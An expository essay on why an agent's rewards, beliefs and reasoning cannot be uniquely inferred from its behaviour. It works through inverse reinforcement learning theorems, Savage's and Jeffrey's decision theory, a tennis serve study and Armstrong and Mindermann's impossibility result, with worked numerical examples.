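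In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved that an agent's choices reveal the approximate dynamics of its world if the agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of multi-step goals, and if the world is finite and the agent can get from any state to any other. Letcher and colleagues calculate that the agent must be competent at d·n²·m goals, where *d* is the depth of the goals, *n* the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 10 states, 3 actions and a depth of 10, that is 3,000 goals.

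In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) varied the environment instead of the goal. They proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it still makes nearly the best decisions after any of a large set of changes to that environment. If the agent always makes the best decision, the model is exact. The proof covers tasks in which the agent's decision affects its reward directly, not by changing other parts of the environment.

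Both results assume that the agent succeeds, which mostly rules out the false beliefs a learner would want to find. A person whose map of the maze is the wrong way round will fail at some goals, so neither theorem applies to them. The bets would still reveal what they think, provided they choose the side they consider more likely, which is an assumption about how they reason rather than how well they do. Reddy and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they use tasks with known goals to learn people's beliefs.

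### What tennis servers believe

In sport, real people compete for a goal that seems obvious. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied how top professionals choose between serving to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. They assumed that winning a service game, the run of points in which one player serves, is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. They wanted to infer what servers believed about their chances of landing a serve in each direction and of then winning the rally.

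Anderson and colleagues first estimated the true chances from match records and calculated the best serve in every situation. In all ten pairings of elite men they examined most closely, the best strategy won clearly more often than the player's own. It would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to about 92%, if Djokovic didn't adapt. They then fitted models in which each server chooses well according to his own beliefs, and concluded that false beliefs cause most of the lost games. This conclusion follows partly from the method. The models assume that players maximise something, so they can explain a poor serve only by a false belief or by noise, and the estimated noise was small.

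The inferred beliefs also depend on what the player is trying to maximise. Anderson and colleagues compared three possibilities: winning the current serve, the current point or the whole service game. Each assumption implies a different set of beliefs, and so a different chance of winning a service game:

| | Actual share won | If he maximises each serve | If he maximises each point | If he maximises the game |
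|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal serving to Federer | 79% | 81% | 81% | 64% |
| Murray serving to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Djokovic serving to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 85% | 80% |

Nadal's serves to Federer imply that he is far too pessimistic if he is trying to win the game, but that his beliefs are about right overall if he is thinking only about the current point. The model of a player who looks ahead to the whole game fitted best for only one of the ten pairings, Djokovic serving to Nadal. So even when everyone agrees that the player wants to win, the learner still has to work out whether he is trying to win the point or the game at each moment.

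Rawat and Rust explain that the beliefs are identifiable because the reward is known and the model restricts the form they can take. The model describes the beliefs with 32 numbers, whereas a separate chance for every situation and direction would need 1,788. Anderson and colleagues also chose the beliefs that best fitted both the serves and their outcomes, which pulls the estimates towards the truth. Choices alone reveal mainly how one direction compares with another, as in the example of the doors, so much of the information about the overall level comes from the records of who won.

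Researchers also disagree about whether there are mistakes to explain. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves from about 3,000 matches. They found that men's win rates were remarkably close to what game theory predicts for players who choose well. Anderson and colleagues reply to this line of research that pooling serves hides differences that appear when the analysis accounts for where the player served before. When they left out that history, their own tests usually found no difference either. Their test is more sensitive, but they typically had only 100 to 200 service games for each pairing, and their preferred model of play has 44 parameters.

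Asking players does not easily settle what they believe, because their answers can differ from their behaviour. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment in which college players named targets that were more aggressive than the best ones for them, but their serves landed closer to the best targets. A learner that relied on the named targets would conclude that the players were overconfident, while one that relied on the serves would conclude that their beliefs were nearly accurate.

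Players may also care about how they win. Someone who enjoys hitting an unreturnable serve will aim for the corners more often than winning requires. A learner that assumes he cares only about winning will conclude that he overestimates his chances when he aims for them.

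## Why rewards and beliefs cannot both be read from behaviour

A learner that knows neither what someone values nor what they believe can't tell from any action whether the person enjoys it or is overconfident about how it will turn out. Even if the learner has recorded the person's policy perfectly and knows that they follow the softmax rule exactly, it can't rule out any belief they might hold about how the world works.

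### A reward for every belief

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability. Take any believed dynamics B, however strange, and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. Now define the reward

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ B(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summing over next states s′

Someone with this reward and these beliefs will follow exactly the policy π. The reward formula is the one Cao and colleagues proved for known dynamics, with B in place of T. As before, the last term of the reward cancels the expected future value, which leaves each action worth log π(a | s) + v(s), and the softmax rule turns that back into π(a | s). The proof needs the transition probabilities to sum to 1 but not to be true, so it works equally well for false beliefs. With the dynamics fixed, only the values *v* are free, one for each state. A learner that doesn't know the demonstrator's beliefs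 has to let B vary as well. In the world with 10 states and 3 actions, the policy then fixes 20 of the 300 unknowns and leaves 270 belief numbers and 10 values undetermined.

The formula shows that behaviour doesn't rule out any beliefs, which is a stronger result than counting the unknowns gave, since that showed only that the answer isn't unique. The formula also works for any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, so the learner can't rule out any degree of impatience either. Rawat and Rust trace the general result, that a policy doesn't determine the rewards, beliefs and discounting behind it, to several papers from the 1990s and early 2000s.

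The trade-off is easier to see by starting from a real person, with reward R, beliefs B and value function V. For any other beliefs B′, the reward

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ [B(s′ | s, a) − B′(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

gives every action the same value as before. If an action looks less promising under the new beliefs, the reward for taking it rises by exactly the amount that the future has lost.

Programs that estimate rewards and beliefs together run into this directly. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that such a program has two ways to make the demonstrator's actions look better than the alternatives. It can raise the rewards that follow those actions, or it can change the believed dynamics so that the actions seem to lead to more valuable states. Without some further constraint, it can't distinguish a high reward from false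 optimism. (They add a preference for accurate beliefs, which they say helps "to some extent".)

### A heater with an unmarked lever

Suppose someone rents a room with a heater controlled by an unmarked lever. Every hour the room is either warm or cold, and the tenant pushes the lever up or down. Whatever the temperature, the tenant pushes the lever up 73% of the time. The tenant discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.5 per hour.

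A tenant who thinks that up means heat expects a 90% chance of a warm room an hour after pushing up and a 10% chance after pushing down. A tenant who thinks that up means cold expects the reverse. Under either belief, the current temperature does not affect these chances.

To find a reward for each belief, let *v* be 2.5 for the warm room and 0 for the cold one. The logarithms of the two choice probabilities are −0.31 for up and −1.31 for down. If up means heat, the next state has an expected value of 2.25 after pushing up and 0.25 after pushing down. After discounting, these become about 1.13 and 0.13. In the cold room the formula gives

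- up: −0.31 + 0 − 1.13 = −1.44
- down: −1.31 + 0 − 0.13 = −1.44

In the warm room, both rewards are 2.5 higher. Adding 1.44 to every reward doesn't change any choices, so this tenant values the cold room at 0 and the warm room at 2.5, and doesn't care about the lever itself.

If up means cold, the two expected values swap. In the cold room, the reward is −0.31 − 0.13 = −0.44 for up and −1.31 − 1.13 = −2.44 for down. Adding 1.44 to each gives 1 and −1. This tenant also likes warmth, but enjoys pushing the lever up enough to do it despite expecting a colder room.

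We could have chosen any function *v*, so the second belief also fits other rewards. Setting *v* to −2.5 for the warm room gives a third tenant, who dislikes warmth and doesn't care about the lever.

| | Thinks that up means | Cold room, up | Cold room, down | Warm room, up | Warm room, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth-lover | Heat | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Lever-lover | Cold | 1 | −1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
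| Cold-lover | Cold | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

All three push the lever up 73% of the time, and all three reason equally well. Suppose that up means heat, as the warmth-lover thinks. The room is then warm about 68% of the time, which suits the warmth-lover but makes the cold-lover miserable. A program that took over the heating could not work out from even a complete record of the lever whether to keep the room warm or cold.

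### What state-only rewards rule out

The learner might assume that people care about a room's temperature and not about levers. This assumption rules out the lever-lover but not the cold-lover, whose reward depends only on the temperature.

The learner can still infer something about beliefs from the assumption. If rewards depend only on the state, an action can be attractive only because of where it seems to lead, so a tenant who pushes up more often than down must think the two pushes have different effects. Without the assumption, the learner couldn't rule out that the tenant thinks the lever isn't connected to anything and pushes it up for fun.

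The tenant's behaviour also restricts how the lever's believed effect can vary between states. Let *e* be the amount by which the tenant thinks pushing the lever up rather than down raises the chance of a warm room. If rewards depend only on the state, the log-odds of pushing up are 0.5 × *e* × (V(warm) − V(cold)). The tenant pushes up equally often whether the room is warm or cold, so *e* must be the same in both states. Someone who thought the lever had half as much effect in a warm room would push it up less often there.

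However, the learner knows only that *e* times the difference in value is 2. A tenant who thinks the lever works half as well and cares twice as much about warmth behaves exactly like the warmth-lover. The cold-lover does too, because both numbers are negative and their product is also 2.

In the larger world, a state-only reward has 10 numbers and the beliefs still have 270. The 20 comparisons between actions leave at least 260 of these 280 numbers undetermined. Behaviour can also no longer refute the assumption that the reward is state-only. It can when the learner knows the dynamics, because many policies then fit no state-only reward, but every policy fits one when beliefs are free. The learner can choose a *v* that is very high in one state and very low in another, then explain how often the person takes each action by choosing the believed chances that it leads to those two states.

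### What a known reward rules out

Every belief fits the behaviour under some reward, but some rewards don't fit it under any belief. Someone who values nothing gives every state the same value whatever they believe, so under the softmax rule they choose each option with equal probability. A tenant who pushes the lever up 73% of the time must therefore care about something, whatever they believe.

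More generally, beliefs affect choices only through the discounted value of what comes next, and rewards limit how much that value can vary. Let L(s) = log Σ exp R(s, a), summing over actions, which is the value that state *s* would have if the future didn't count. The true value V(s) is at least L(s) plus γ times the lowest value of any state, and at most L(s) plus γ times the highest. It follows that

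max V − min V ≤ (max L − min L) / (1 − γ)

The expected values of the next state after two actions can't differ by more than the left side. So whatever the person believes, the log-odds of choosing *a* over *b* can't differ from R(s, a) − R(s, b) by more than

γ (max L − min L) / (1 − γ)

For the warmth-lover, max L − min L is 2.5, and with γ = 0.5 the limit is also 2.5. No belief could make someone with those values push the lever up more than about 92% of the time. If a tenant pushes it up 95% of the time, the learner can conclude that the tenant has different values, provided it is right about the noise and the discount factor. The limit is much higher for people who plan far ahead. With γ = 0.9 it is 22.5, which allows odds of billions to one.

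A learner that treats the reward as known, as in the tennis study, can therefore discover that it has the reward wrong, but one that assumes the beliefs and leaves the reward free will always find a reward that fits the behaviour.

### Savage's theorem and its hidden premise

Bets could fully reveal what the owner of the drifting boat believed, because the learner knew what winning and losing were worth whichever shore the boat was on. Decision theorists had hoped to learn beliefs from bets without knowing any values in advance. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the most influential attempt.

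In Savage's framework, a *state* is a way the world might be, independent of what the person does, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) retells his first example, in which a man is finishing an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and there is a sixth that may be good or rotten. These possibilities are the two states. If he breaks the sixth egg into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelet in the first state and no omelet in the second. If he throws it away, he gets a five-egg omelet in both, but in the first he has wasted a good egg.

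The person ranks every possible act, including bets that nobody would offer in practice. Savage finds out which of two events the person thinks more likely by asking which one they would rather stake a prize on. He requires the answer to be the same for every prize. He also requires that someone who prefers one prize to another still prefers it if they get it only in a particular event, unless they treat that event as impossible. If the ranking satisfies these and a few other postulates, it matches the ranking by expected utility,

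Σ p(s) u(f(s)), summing over states *s*

where f(s) is the consequence of act *f* in state *s*. Savage proved that only one probability *p* will do, and that the utility *u* is fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit. This looks like a complete separation of beliefs from values.

It depends on a premise that the postulates don't contain. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, takes any other probability *q* that gives every state some chance (as *p* must too), and lets the utility of a consequence *x* depend on the state in which the person receives it:

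u_s(x) = [p(s) / q(s)] u(x)

Multiplying by *q(s)* cancels the denominator, so every act has the same expected utility as before. If *q* gives a state half the probability that *p* did, the utility of every outcome in that state doubles. We therefore can't tell from the person's ranking of acts which description is correct, and the ranking satisfies Savage's postulates under both.

Savage's probability is therefore unique only among descriptions in which a consequence has the same utility in every state. His postulates guarantee that one such description exists, but not that it is the right one. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls state-independent utility a "convention" with no consequences for choice.

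Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) used currencies to illustrate the problem. Suppose an election will settle the exchange rate between dollars and francs. If the left wins, a franc will buy one dollar, and if the right wins, it will buy two. A voter thinks each side has an even chance and values every dollar equally. When the prizes are in dollars, she is equally happy to bet on either side. When the prizes are in francs, she is indifferent between two francs if the left wins and one franc if the right wins. A theorist who assumes that a franc is always worth the same to her will conclude that she gives the left a one-in-three chance. Her bets satisfy the postulates in both currencies, so the theorist can't tell from them which currency has a constant value to her.

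### Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation

The best-known objection to Savage's premise comes from a private letter, *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops its example. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, so she would like to know what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets. But his life would be very different if she died, and money might be worth more or less to him then.

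Suppose that *x* dollars are worth *x* to him if she survives. Baccelli considers four ways he might feel about money if she dies:

| What *x* dollars are worth if she dies | His real opinion of the chance that she dies | What his bets imply under Savage's method |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 1/2 | No consistent answer |
| −*x* | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| The same for every *x* | 1/2 | The chance is 0 |
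| *x*/2 | 1/2 | The chance is 1/3 |

In the first two cases the theorist can tell that something is wrong, because each Mr Smith's preferences break one of Savage's postulates. When the prize is $100, the first Mr Smith would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives than bet on her death. When the prize is $9, he would rather bet on her death. The second would give up worldly things after her death and wouldn't want the money, so he prefers a bet he can't win to a bet on her dying.

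The last two Mr Smiths satisfy all the postulates. The third would be too devastated to care about money if his wife died, so he never bets on her death, and the theorist reports that he is certain she will live. The fourth would enjoy money half as much if she died, so he wants twice as large a prize to bet on her death as on her survival. The theorist tells Mrs Smith that her husband gives her a two-in-three chance of surviving, when he thinks it is one in two. She might decide to have the operation because of that answer.

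Savage had already responded to cases of this kind in his book by describing the consequences more fully. Gaifman and Liu discuss his example of a woman who must buy either a tennis racquet or a bathing suit before a picnic, without knowing whether it will be near water. The value of a racquet depends on where the picnic is, so Savage says the real consequences are experiences rather than the racquet and the suit. One such experience is a refreshing swim with friends, and another is sitting on a beach with a new racquet while the friends swim. Similarly, Mr Smith's consequences would be "$100 richer and still married" and "$100 richer and a widower". Each description now includes the state, so the value of a consequence no longer varies with the state.

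Savage's theorem also assumes that every consequence is available in every state. To apply it, Mr Smith would have to rank impossible acts, such as one that leaves him $100 richer and still married even if the operation kills his wife. Gaifman and Liu raise the same objection about the omelet, since the theorem requires a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. They prove that in problems with finitely many acts, events and consequences, only two consequences need to be available in every state. This removes most of the impossible acts, but not the ambiguity about beliefs. The person must prefer the same one of the two consequences in every state, but the preference could still be twice as strong in one state as in another, in which case the earlier rescaling still works.

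So the theorist can offer sums of money as prizes in any state, but can't be sure that their value stays the same from state to state. Complete descriptions of how things turn out do keep the same value, but the theorist can't offer them in every state.

### Evidence beyond bets

Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) proposed asking for hypothetical preferences as well as actual ones. Suppose Mr Smith's real bets show that he is indifferent between $100 if his wife lives and $200 if she dies. The theorist then asks what he would choose if he knew that her chance of living was one half. If he would still be indifferent, money must be worth half as much to him after her death, and his real bets imply that he thinks she has an even chance of living. If he would instead be indifferent between equal prizes, money is worth the same to him either way, and his real bets imply that he thinks she has a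 two-in-three chance.

This works only if money has the same value in the imagined case as in the real one. It also requires more than observed behaviour, because nobody can watch Mr Smith act on a belief he doesn't hold. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must likewise draw on preferences that can't be observed in choices.

Other economists, following Jacques Drèze, have argued that choices can reveal the beliefs of someone who can influence which state occurs. Mr Smith would have this influence if he could perform the operation himself. In his later paper, Baccelli accepts that such influence can be enough, on some assumptions, but denies that it is necessary. He argues that the problem is less severe for people who don't maximise expected utility. His argument is little help with a demonstrator who follows the softmax rule, because that rule ranks actions by their expected value.

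### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids impossible acts by having people rank propositions, such as "the operation succeeds" or "the operation succeeds and Mr Smith wins $100". They therefore don't have to imagine a prize in a state where it couldn't exist. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true.

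The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem in the 1960s. Rankings that satisfy its conditions fit a probability P and a desirability U, but usually more than one such pair. Set the desirability of learning nothing to zero. Then if P and U fit, so do

P′(X) = P(X) (1 + c U(X)) and U′(X) = U(X) / (1 + c U(X))

for any number *c* that keeps 1 + c U(X) positive for every proposition X. The product of probability and desirability is the same for both pairs. U′ also rises whenever U rises, so the ranking doesn't change.

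For example, suppose Mr Smith gives success and failure even chances, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. With *c* = 0.5, the probability of success becomes 0.75 and its desirability 0.67, while the probability of failure becomes 0.25 and its desirability −2. In the first description, he thinks the chances are even and his hopes and fears are equally strong. In the second, he is optimistic about the operation but fears failure three times as strongly as he hopes for success. Both descriptions rank all propositions in the same way. The probability is unique only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, since any *c* other than zero would then make some probabilities negative.

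Without its hidden premise, Savage's theory leaves much more undetermined than Jeffrey's. In Jeffrey's theory, only the number *c* and the unit of desirability are free, whereas in Savage's the rescaling argument lets the theorist choose a new probability for every state. One reason is that Jeffrey starts from more information, because his ranking includes whether Mr Smith would rather the operation succeeded or failed. Savage's bets don't reveal this preference, because adding a constant to the utility of everything that happens if she dies changes none of Mr Smith's choices.

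### Probability as a way of summarising choices

One reply is that a probability and a utility are just a compact way to describe a person's choices. On this view, if two pairs describe the same choices, neither is more correct, and a theorist may as well use the one with state-independent utility because it is simpler. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict Mr Smith's next bet, as long as his beliefs and values stay the same, because every pair that fits his choices gives the same predictions.

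The reply doesn't work for a learner that combines someone's values with its own knowledge of the world. Suppose Mr Smith's wife is having an operation, and he asks a program to choose between a contract that pays $100 if she lives and one that pays $100 if she dies. His bets fit two explanations equally well. He may think her chances are even and value money half as much if she dies, or he may think she has a two-in-three chance of living and value money the same either way. The program has hospital records showing that only 40% of such operations succeed.

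| | Pays if she lives | Pays if she dies |
|---|---|---|
| Even chances, money worth half: his beliefs | 50 | 25 |
| Two-in-three chance, money worth the same: his beliefs | 67 | 33 |
| Money worth half: hospital's figures | 40 | 30 |
| Money worth the same: hospital's figures | 40 | 60 |

With Mr Smith's own beliefs, both accounts must favour the first contract by two to one, because they describe the same choices. With the hospital's figures, the first account still favours that contract but the second favours the other. The better choice depends on how much money would be worth to him after his wife's death, which the program cannot infer from any bet he has made.

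Even predicting what someone will do becomes harder once they learn something new. If Mr Smith sees the hospital's figures and believes them, he will choose the first contract if one account is right and the second if the other is. The program could avoid choosing between the accounts by always combining his values with his original beliefs, but then it would repeat any mistake he makes about his wife's chances.

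## When the way a person reasons is also unknown

The people at the doors, the tenants and Mr Smith could want and believe many different things, but the learner usually assumed it knew how they turned wants and beliefs into choices. It doesn't know this about real people, who follow habits, plan badly and give in to temptation. To help them, it has to decide which of their choices were mistakes.

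The AI researcher Paul Christiano separated this difficulty from the practical ones in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to work out from the table, even roughly, what the person wants. Christiano thought this was far from solved. A perfectly accurate model of the person only lets a program imitate them. To do better than the person, the program has to identify their mistakes, and a more accurate model doesn't help with that because the table doesn't mark which decisions are bad. Christiano therefore called the model of people's errors "the main affair". He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, but doubted they would work for designing a city or running a company.

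### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a version of their Occam's razor paper, proved a theorem about a learner much like Christiano's. It has four premises:

- The learner knows the environment, including the true dynamics.
- The learner knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in states they never reach.
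- The person has a reward function, which can be any assignment of numbers between −1 and 1 to actions in states.
- The person has a planner, which can be any function from reward functions to policies.

The first two premises give the learner more than any real learner could have, so more data can't solve the problem. The problem comes from the fourth premise. A planner is like a table with a row for every possible reward function, and each row lists what the person would do if they had that reward function. But the person has only one reward function, so the learner sees the contents of one row without knowing which row it is.

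### Every reward fits every policy

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner *p* with p(R) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

This planner is strange, but any planner with π in the row for R would work too, whatever its other rows contain. Suppose a person likes cake, dislikes it or doesn't care, and always goes through the left door or always through the right. A planner assigns a door to each of the three tastes, so there are eight planners. For each taste, four of the eight send the person left. If the learner considers all eight equally likely, whatever the person's taste, seeing the person go left doesn't change its opinion of their taste. It becomes more confident that they like cake only if it already thought that cake-lovers were more likely than others to go left.

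Behaviour does rule out some planners, such as one that goes right whatever the reward, and it can rule out combinations of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who inferred simulated agents' tastes in restaurants from their movements around a grid. Of the six planners the learner considered, some were noisily rational and others could be diverted from their long-term plans by a nearby doughnut shop. One finding was that an agent either made very noisy choices or didn't foresee its own temptations. Noisy choices can look like weak preferences between restaurants, so behaviour linked the planner to the reward without determining either. The method inferred preferences fairly well overall, but none of its planners worked against the agent's own preferences.

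### Three degenerate explanations

Three explanations fit any policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. All three fit the person at the doors, who goes left 73% of the time.

The first combines a reward of zero for everything, meaning the person wants nothing, with an *indifferent planner*, which ignores the reward and goes left 73% of the time.

The second combines a *greedy planner*, which considers only the immediate reward, with a reward for doing whatever the person does. If the person always went left, the reward could be 1 for going left and 0 for going right. If they go left 73% of the time, the reward for each action can be the logarithm of the probability that they take it, with the planner applying the softmax rule to these immediate rewards. On this account, the person never misjudges the future, since they consider only immediate rewards.

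The third reverses the sign of the second reward and combines it with an *anti-greedy planner*, which favours the actions with the lowest immediate reward, so this person usually does what they like least.

| | Reward for left | Reward for right | Reward for cake | Better door for this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 | Left |
| Anti-greedy | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0 | Right |

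None of the three explanations gives cake any value. A program designed to help would open the left door for the second person and the right door for the third, and nothing it did would matter to the first.

Reversing both the reward and the planner in a more ordinary explanation also produces one that predicts the same behaviour. Suppose a cake-lover values cake at 2 and knows the true chances of finding it, 0.9 behind the left door and 0.4 behind the right. The reversed version is a person who values cake at −2 and whose planner favours actions with low value. The left door is worth −1.8 to this person and the right door −0.8, so they go left 73% of the time, as the cake-lover does. The mistaken cake-hater in the earlier example went left because of a false belief, whereas this person knows the true chances and usually goes left because their planner favours the worse option.

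### Why knowing the real dynamics doesn't help

The planner includes the person's beliefs, so a learner that had to infer both rewards and beliefs was already choosing among planners, but only those that follow the softmax rule. Now the candidates also include planners that use beliefs differently or not at all.

Even if a learner knew the true chances of cake and knew that the person's beliefs were accurate, it couldn't tell the cake-lover from the mirror-image cake-hater, because the two differ only in what they want and how they use their beliefs to choose.

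Behavior is also more ambiguous when the planner is unknown than when only rewards and beliefs are. Under the softmax rule, someone who values nothing must choose each option equally often, and no belief could make a tenant with the warmth-lover's values push the lever up more than about 92% of the time. Neither limit holds when the planner is unknown. A tenant with those values might push the lever up 95% of the time out of habit, or only 5% of the time out of perversity.

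### Why more environments don't remove the ambiguity

If the learner knows how someone reasons, it can often learn more about their values by changing their surroundings. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that always acts optimally. They separated two sources of ambiguity:

- *Representational* ambiguity remains in every environment. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes only the units. A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because every action is optimal for an agent that values nothing.
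- *Experimental* ambiguity arises because behaviour in one environment may be optimal under several rewards that really do differ.

Amin and Singh proved that if the learner can impose any dynamics, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to remove the second kind. Their result does not require the learner to recognise an agent with a constant reward.

Their proof depends on the agent being optimal in every environment. If the planner can be anything, the person's behaviour in a hundred environments is one long policy, and the theorem still applies. For any reward, some planner takes that reward and the environment and returns what the person does there.

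New environments can still eliminate some explanations. If someone swaps the chances of cake behind the doors and the person then goes left 27% of the time, the greedy explanation with fixed rewards for the two doors is wrong, because it predicts 73%. But the mirror-image cake-hater also switches to 27%, and will match the cake-lover in every other environment too, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

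### How badly a program could do

Two accounts of someone's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still lead a program to treat that person very differently. A reader of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short essay about the theorem, gave the example of a program that takes a person's coffee drinking to be a mistake and helps them to stop. Another program might decide that the mistake is never having tried heroin, since the person would behave as if they wanted it once they had. In physics, by contrast, two theories that make the same predictions are often equally useful. The essay's example is a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts, which an engineer could use in place of general relativity.

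Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by *regret*, the difference between the value a program achieves for someone and the most it could have achieved. Suppose cake is worth either 1 or −1 to the person, opening a door has no value in itself, and the program chooses the doors from now on:

| What the program does | Regret if the person likes cake | Regret if the person dislikes cake |
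|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always goes right | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copies the person | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each row adds up to 0.5, the difference in value between the better door and the worse one. So whatever the program does, its regret is at least 0.25 for one of the two possible people.

The general proof uses the same idea. Take the reward function R with the largest gap between the best and worst policies. The reward −R has the same gap, with best and worst exchanged. Whatever policy the program follows, its regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the whole gap, so one of them is at least half of it. No policy can have a regret larger than this gap under any reward. Therefore, for every policy π,

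max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

where the maximum on the left is over all rewards, and the one on the right is over all rewards and all policies π′. (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had proved a similar bound for programs that receive unreliable reward signals.)

This inequality doesn't involve the person's behaviour, so it would hold even for a program that had never observed the person. By the first theorem, every reward fits the observed policy, so watching the person rules out neither R nor −R and leaves the bound unchanged.

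*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a similar argument for a single decision. Suppose two possible people would leave exactly the same records, but the best action is different for each. A program that sees only the records has the same probability of choosing each action in both cases. Its chances of being right for the first person and for the second therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. The paper notes that it may still be possible to learn someone's preferences, but more records of the same kind won't help.

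The regret bound describes the worst case, regardless of how likely it is. If a learner has good reason to be 95% sure that the person likes cake, always going left has an expected regret of only 0.025. This is compatible with the theorem, but the learner can't get the 95% from the person's behaviour alone.

The bound also applies to a program that copies the person, because under some reward compatible with the person's behaviour, that behaviour is close to the worst possible. Hardly anyone believes that real people act so badly by their own values. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected, in published comments, that existing methods often perform well enough without recovering the true reward, and come with some guarantees. That objection is fair if the aim is to match a competent demonstrator. But treating the demonstrator as competent means assuming something about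 the planner, and Christiano was asking how to do better than the demonstrator.

### The comparison with Hume

The philosopher David Hume argued that we cannot derive what ought to be from premises that are only about what is. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of this gap between "is" and "ought". The person's behaviour is the "is" and their reward is the "ought", and inferring the reward from the behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward influences the behaviour.

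The comparison fits only partly. That someone likes cake is a fact about them, whether or not anyone ought to give them any. The learner may be unable to infer this fact from the person's choices because it has looked at too few kinds of fact, rather than because it is trying to derive what ought to be done from facts.

An example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix suggests as much. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but calling fits both. If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's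 manner, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. Human brains have no named variables, so the learner would have to work out what their parts represent.

Hume's gap matters more when the learner has to decide what counts as a mistake. A complete description of someone's brain might not settle how they would act if they reasoned well. Christiano suspected that cognitive science was more likely to show that this question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. If so, to choose a planner the learner must judge what good reasoning would be for this person, and it can't derive that judgement from any description of them.

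Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that distinguish between explanations of the same policy *normative assumptions*. Their example is a contestant in a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. His behaviour is consistent with his having wanted to do exactly this. If a learner assumed that shame and regret signal that someone has failed to get what they wanted, it would have evidence that he was trying to spell the word correctly. It would also have to avoid concluding that the best way to help people is to stop them from expressing regret.

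### Is the theorem trivial?

The proof takes one line, and it works because the premises allow any connection between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann call the result "not surprising" for this reason. One possible reply is that nobody needs to consider planners that ignore or oppose the person's wishes.

A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal statement of the result, objected to Armstrong that a single observation was enough to reject the anti-rational explanation, in which people want the opposite of what they do. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which under that explanation meant he wanted to stab himself. He compared the theorem to concluding that an equation must be hard to solve because zero isn't a solution. Armstrong replied that a few absurd explanations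 are easy to reject, but a vast number of others remain, and nobody has stated the "obvious" assumptions precisely enough to narrow them down to the right one.

The knife example doesn't refute the theorem, because it assumes that the reader didn't want to stab himself. That assumption is very reasonable, but it is about his reward and didn't come from watching him. The two really disagreed about how many such assumptions a learner needs, which the theorem doesn't establish.

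Sometimes a modest assumption is enough to work out what a person values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, without specifying how they reason. The learner keeps every reward under which the behaviour stays within that limit. In the doors example, with cake worth 1 or −1, the person's choices fall short by 0.13 per visit if they like cake and 0.37 if they don't. With a limit of 0.2, the learner can conclude that they like cake, but with a limit of 0.4 it can't tell. Someone has to supply the limit, and the person's choices can't show whether it is right.

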